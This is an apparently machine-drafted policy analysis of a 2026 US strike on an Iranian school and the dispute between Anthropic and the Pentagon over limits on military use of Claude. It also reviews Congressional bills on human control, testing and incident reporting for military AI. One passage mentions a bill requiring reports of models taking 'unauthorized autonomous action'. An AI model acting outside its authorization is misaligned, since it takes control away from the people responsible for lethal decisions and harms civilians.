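The best-supported explanation is that the Pentagon relied on old data. In March, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. CNN found that a military intelligence database still listed the building as a military site, according to Particle.news. Three sources later told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)).

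Accounts of AI's role in the strike on an Iranian school have conflicted. US officials at first told The New York Times that AI was probably not to blame, according to a discussion on Science Friday. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review who listed overreliance on AI among the causes, with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes that investigation, but its headline goes further than the findings.

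If these reports are right, Maven may have complied perfectly when it recommended the site, because its record described a military site. A more accurate system would have detected that the record was old, compared it with recent images and alerted an analyst to check. That warning would have delayed the strike, and a buyer who counted only compliance might have recorded it as a fault.

#### What human approval can catch

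In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) distinguish tools that advise people from weapons that act alone, and point out that criticism of one does not always apply to the other. A person can catch an advisory tool's mistake, but the main danger the paper describes for these tools is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too readily.

The pace of the Iran campaign made careful checking harder. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and reportedly 13,000 by April 6, according to The Next Web. If an analyst needed an hour to check each target against recent images, the first day's targets would take 125 analysts an eight-hour shift. Planners could have checked many targets before the war, but the reports of ignored warnings suggest they didn't check all of them.

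Shanahan, Project Maven's founder, warned at a Stanford workshop that making more decisions doesn't help if they are the wrong ones: "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?" Faster analysis can also give staff time for a second look, if commanders don't use that time to add targets.

#### Amodei's answer

Amodei called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" in a June interview with Bloomberg. He said that Anthropic didn't know exactly how the military had used its models, but that the use described to him "doesn't even violate our red lines", since a human makes the final decision (Paul, 2026, *Amodei smiles awkwardly, says Claude use in strike that killed 120 girls*).

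That is a fair reading of Anthropic's terms, because helping a person choose targets abroad is neither lethal autonomous warfare nor mass surveillance of Americans. The Next Web objected that if Amodei didn't know how the military used Claude, he couldn't know whether a human had really made the decision. The objection is sound for the Minab strike, where Amodei had to rely on the Pentagon's account, but it doesn't change what the terms allowed.

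The limits that Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over would not have prevented a mistake like the one at Minab. Both sides accepted AI advice on targets as long as a person approved each strike, but that person can approve a target without noticing that the data behind it is outdated.

### What military users rewarded

Anthropic told the district court that, apart from the dispute over its terms, it had "only ever received positive feedback about Claude's performance" from government customers. Central Command reportedly used Claude within hours of Trump's ban, which fits the company's account and suggests that commanders trusted the model to do useful work in a war.

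Good performance did not protect Anthropic when it refused a contract term. Michael doesn't seem to have cited any wrong answer from the model in his written case for excluding the company, which is dated two days after the Minab strike. No AI supplier is publicly known to have lost a contract or had to accept an error limit because of the strike. That could be the right outcome if the fault lay with the database and the people who approved the target.

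The evidence suggests that military users value both accuracy and compliance but find compliance much easier to reward. A soldier notices a refusal at once, but investigators may need months to work out whether the data, the software or a person was at fault for a strike on the wrong target.

On July 13, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release its findings on the school strike in Minab, Iran (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By October 23 the Pentagon still hadn't published the inquiry, and AI's role was unresolved. Anthropic can't see how the military used Claude. Unless the Pentagon tells it, the company can't find out whether Claude processed the record on the school, and can't train a later model to check such records.

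## Who should set the limits

The Pentagon said it had no plans for either use that Anthropic prohibited, so the two sides were arguing largely about who may prohibit a use. The Pentagon thinks only the elected government should decide that. Anthropic thinks a supplier may decline to sell its product for a use it considers unsafe. Others want Congress to write the limits, so that they don't depend on a defense secretary or a company.

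### The case for the elected government

Americans elect the president, who chooses the defense secretary, and military officers answer to both, but voters have no say in who runs an AI company. Joel Thayer of AFPI, the think tank that supported the government in court, wants the terms of war set by "those most accountable to the American people and not by profit-seeking corporations."

AFPI also argues that once a company becomes "materially intertwined with national-security operations", the government may treat its conditions as a supply chain concern (O'Neill, 2026, *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*). AFPI says a supplier that can withhold or alter its technology creates a risk even if it has no wish to sabotage anything. If software stops working during a mission, the commander faces the same problem whatever the supplier's motive.

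The usual objection to calling a supplier's limit a "veto" is that the Pentagon can still carry out the operation with another model or with none. MeriTalk noted that even Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic left the department free to change suppliers lawfully. The strength of this objection depends on whether an alternative is ready to use. The Pentagon found a replacement for Claude within hours but took about seven months to install it, and a supplier's limit could have obstructed an operation during that time.

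AFPI's complaint about dependence applies best to a supplier that adds limits after the military has come to rely on its product. Anthropic says its limits were there from the start and that the Pentagon wanted to change the terms.

Democratic accountability also requires voters to know what officials have done. The Pentagon hadn't published its inquiry into the Minab school strike almost eight months later. Congress is also part of the elected government, and it never voted on the "any lawful use" policy.

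### The case for the supplier

Anthropic trains and tests Claude, so it has seen failures that a buyer may not have seen. Manufacturers commonly set limits on how customers should use a product, as when a ladder maker prints a maximum load on the label. Someone who overloads a ladder mostly endangers himself, but if a targeting system fails, the victims may be civilians who never agreed to the risk. The buyer's willingness to take that risk therefore doesn't settle who should set the limits.

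Anthropic's supporters also object to the government punishing a company over its terms of sale. People can share this objection even if they think Anthropic's limits were unwise. On June 16, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation filed a brief urging Judge Lin to rule for Anthropic. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Watchdog Group Files Brief Slamming Federal Actions Against Anthropic* (2026) described the penalties as a "government-wide boycott".

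The main weakness in the supplier's case is that Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude. Military testers with classified data may know better how well the model does a particular job. Anthropic's knowledge of the model gives it good reason to warn the buyer, and perhaps to publish failure rates, but the buyer might reasonably want to make the final decision.

Anthropic based the surveillance limit mainly on its values, so its knowledge of the product does even less to justify that limit. A company may refuse work because of its values, as a printer may turn down a pamphlet, but its refusal doesn't determine what the country should allow.

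A supplier's limit also protects the public only until a competitor takes the work, as happened with Project Maven and again with Claude.

### The case for Congress

A statute would bind every supplier and every defense secretary until Congress changed it. No company could win business by dropping a limit the law imposed on all of them. A statute would also limit the Pentagon's existing contracts, because an "any lawful use" clause would normally stop permitting a use once Congress banned it.

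In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published by the Center for American Progress on October 22, Allison McManus urged Congress to put robust limits in the 2027 defense authorization act, the annual law that sets Pentagon policy. Given its argument about accountability, AFPI has little reason to object in principle, since members of Congress are elected too.

The practical objections are more serious. Companies release new models every few weeks, while Congress passes one defense authorization act a year. A ban could also remain in force after the reasons for it are gone, as a supplier's limit can, and lifting it would take another act of Congress.

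Enforcement is difficult too, since outsiders rarely learn enough about a classified program to sue. Congress can ask questions and withhold money, but the Pentagon doesn't always cooperate, as its latest budget request for its operational testing office (DOT&E) showed.

Congress has the best claim to set limits for the whole country. The Pentagon should decide how to fight within those limits, and suppliers should remain free to turn down work. A supplier's refusal matters most when Congress has not yet acted.

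### Making models replaceable

The Pentagon could also make the argument matter less by never depending on one supplier. Wei and Shu call this aim "decision sovereignty", meaning that the state controls which model and version handle a task, what the rules and refusals are, what the logs record and who gives final approval.

Suppose an analyst wants a summary of some intercepted messages. In the system that Wei and Shu propose, government-owned software labels the messages by source and reliability and sends them to an approved model. The model returns its answer in a standard format, and the software checks it against the government's own rules. A person reviews doubtful answers, and no model output can trigger an attack by itself. If the supplier withdraws the model, the software sends the work to another model or to a simpler fallback.

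Wei and Shu suggest that buyers ask whether a mission could continue if a supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. In February, the Pentagon would have struggled to answer yes for Claude. A system built to Wei and Shu's design would probably have let it switch models faster, though they did not test the design. Such a system would also have weakened AFPI's argument, because a supplier has nothing like a veto over a customer that can replace its model in a day.

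This flexibility would require testers to check each substitute separately, so two interchangeable models would need twice as many trials as one. A standard format might also leave out features that made the best model worth buying.

Being able to replace a supplier doesn't help the Pentagon if every available supplier has the same limits. Although the government's software can block a model's answer, it can't make the model give one that its training leads it to refuse. The Pentagon would have to use a weaker model, train its own or try to compel a company, as Hegseth threatened to do. If the suppliers agreed because the technology wasn't ready, their agreement would be useful evidence. If they agreed for political reasons, a few executives would in effect be setting military policy, which is what AFPI fears.

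If no supplier has limits, the Pentagon can switch models freely, but the only rules left are the law and whatever the department puts in its own software. The department could then loosen its own rules without asking anyone outside. Switching models also doesn't fix mistakes that start outside the model, such as the outdated record at Minab, which could have misled any model that relied on it.

### The Senate committee's bill

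The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the 2027 act on June 10. The Arms Control Association reports that the sections on autonomous weapons and AI largely follow a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted those sections. The committee also used substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Kelly aimed to keep humans in charge of lethal force.

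The Senate Armed Services Committee did not try to ban autonomous weapons, and it urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The committee says in its summary that the provisions would write the Pentagon's existing review process into law. This would matter because Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive Pentagon rules but not statutes.

#### Human judgment and the means to intervene

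The bill would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", the same undefined phrase as in Directive 3000.09. It would add some content by requiring that:

- operators can supervise a system, intervene and stop it
- fail-safe mechanisms let a person take manual control
- controllers receive adequate monitoring data
- the system keeps records of the data and logic it used to select targets

In the earlier example of drones that hunt armored vehicles, the committee's rules would probably let an officer choose the area and type of target and let the drones pick individual vehicles, as long as operators could watch the attack and call it off. If the enemy jammed the radio link, operators couldn't intervene, so the drones might need to break off the attack automatically.

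Kelly's original U.S. Senate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), may have a loophole. It would guarantee human responsibility through the power to stop an attack "when appropriate given system design". If that phrase became law, a manufacturer could argue that a weapon designed to work without a radio link doesn't need a way for operators to stop it.

The record-keeping rule would be hard for a frontier model to satisfy. Conventional software can log which of its rules an object matched, but a language model's explanation of its choice may not reflect how it made that choice.

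#### Testing criteria

The committee would make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that these systems work as expected in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries" and are "sufficiently robust to minimize failures." The first requirement resembles the directive's existing test. Neither requirement sets a failure rate, so testers would still have to decide whether the drones need to identify vehicles correctly 99% of the time or 99.99%. DOT&E would have to do this extra work with about half its former staff.

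Still, this is one of the strongest demands for reliability that anyone in government has made of military AI, and it came from Congress, not from the offices that buy the models.

#### The incident repository

The Pentagon would have to keep a central repository of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Near misses are especially useful because they can reveal a danger before it kills anyone. If an analyst noticed just in time that an AI tool had listed a school as a military site, recording the error in the repository could prompt other units to check their own lists.

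Someone would have to recognize the event as an AI incident, though, and a tool that accurately repeats an outdated record has arguably not failed. A supplier could also use the repository to correct its model only if the Pentagon shared the relevant entries.

#### Nuclear weapons

The bill's firmest rule bans using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon." Members of both parties sought a similar ban in 2023. The wording covers only the decision itself, so a model could apparently still advise a president to launch. That gap matters because models gave inconsistent nuclear advice in the experiment by Jensen and colleagues.

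Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced a separate bill on June 2 that would ban the use of AI for nuclear targeting. The committee left that ban out.

#### Rules for suppliers

The U.S. Senate committee's bill, *S. 4784* (2026), also has sections on competition in AI procurement and on adding alternative models to the Pentagon's generative AI platform. Both are relevant to how easily the Pentagon could replace an AI supplier.

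Another section would have the Pentagon write reporting rules about the security practices of large AI contractors. The rules would cover companies that have or seek Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total and have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years. They would also cover contractors that use such a company's model, so a large integrator could not avoid them by saying its supplier is responsible. In October, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) described a separate bill that would also create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors.

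S. 4656, another bill in the U.S. Congress, would require reports to the Pentagon about dangerous model behavior that a company had not already disclosed, including "unauthorized autonomous action". A hidden restriction that put operations at risk might also qualify. This requirement would partly address the Pentagon's fear of secret limits without excluding a supplier that announces its limits, but it would depend on the supplier's honesty.

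### What the bill omits on surveillance

The committee's bill is less specific about domestic surveillance than other Democratic senators' proposals, according to the Arms Control Association. Most of its detailed safeguards, such as the power to call off an attack, concern weapons. Kelly's bill defines the use of force as "kinetic" force against a target, a definition that doesn't cover searches of personal records.

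Those safeguards would not stop the agency in the earlier example from profiling Americans with purchased data, because it would use no force and select no targets. Whether the profiling was legal would still depend on existing surveillance law, which Anthropic considered out of date. The committee therefore did least about the use that arguably most needed new legislation. It may have held back because other committees handle most surveillance law.

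### The House version and the bill's status

The House bill would tell the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous systems and military AI, taking many of the same issues into account. Trump had already ordered an update to Directive 3000.09, so the House bill would mainly influence what officials consider. A later defense secretary could also rewrite the resulting policy, but would find it much harder to change the Senate committee's statutory requirements.

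A subcommittee draft from the House Armed Services Committee proposed some oversight through a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. It also included a framework for deploying new models rapidly. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) found the House generally friendlier to industry and the Senate at times more rigid.

Neither version appears to have become law by early December 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) records that the Senate voted 50–46 on July 14 to take up its committee's bill, ten votes short of the 60 needed. The House passed its own bill 216–212 on July 22 and attached an unrelated measure on voter eligibility. In September, POGO expected the two chambers to start negotiating a compromise, possibly using the Senate committee's text even though the full Senate had not passed it.

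On November 12, Democrats were still trying to remove a provision on technology cooperation with Israel from the defense bill (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*). In early December, the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page listed documents for the House bill but no compromise text. Such delays are common. Since the 1970s, Congress has enacted the defense act an average of 45 days after the fiscal year begins on October 1, and last year it took 78 days.

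### Which supplier limits the law could replace

If the Senate committee's text became law, suppliers could rely on it for some of their limits but not for others.

| Limit | Senate committee's text | Would a supplier still need its own limit? |
|---|---|---|
| No AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons (not in the published Pentagon terms) | Bans them | No |
| Google: models "should not" be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | Requires human judgment and a way to intervene | Probably not |
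| OpenAI: no directing autonomous weapons where existing rules require human control | Adds to those rules | Mainly so that it can complain of a breach |
| Anthropic: no lethal autonomous warfare | Allows it under conditions | Yes, if it wants a complete ban |
| Anthropic: no mass surveillance of Americans | Less specific than other Democratic proposals | Yes |
| OpenAI: no intentional domestic surveillance | Less specific than other Democratic proposals | Yes |

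If the law required human oversight, OpenAI's weapons clause would become stricter without renegotiation, because the clause depends on what the law requires. Google's weak wording would matter less, since the Pentagon would have to provide that oversight regardless of its contract with Google.

Anthropic would get part of what it wanted on weapons. Independent tests could resolve its technical objection if they were demanding enough and the Pentagon acted on the results. But the law would let the Pentagon use a model that passed, and Anthropic would then have to decide whether to keep its ban and risk being excluded again.

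The law would change much less about surveillance. A supplier that didn't want its model used to profile Americans would still have to put that limit in its contract and persuade the Pentagon to sign it.
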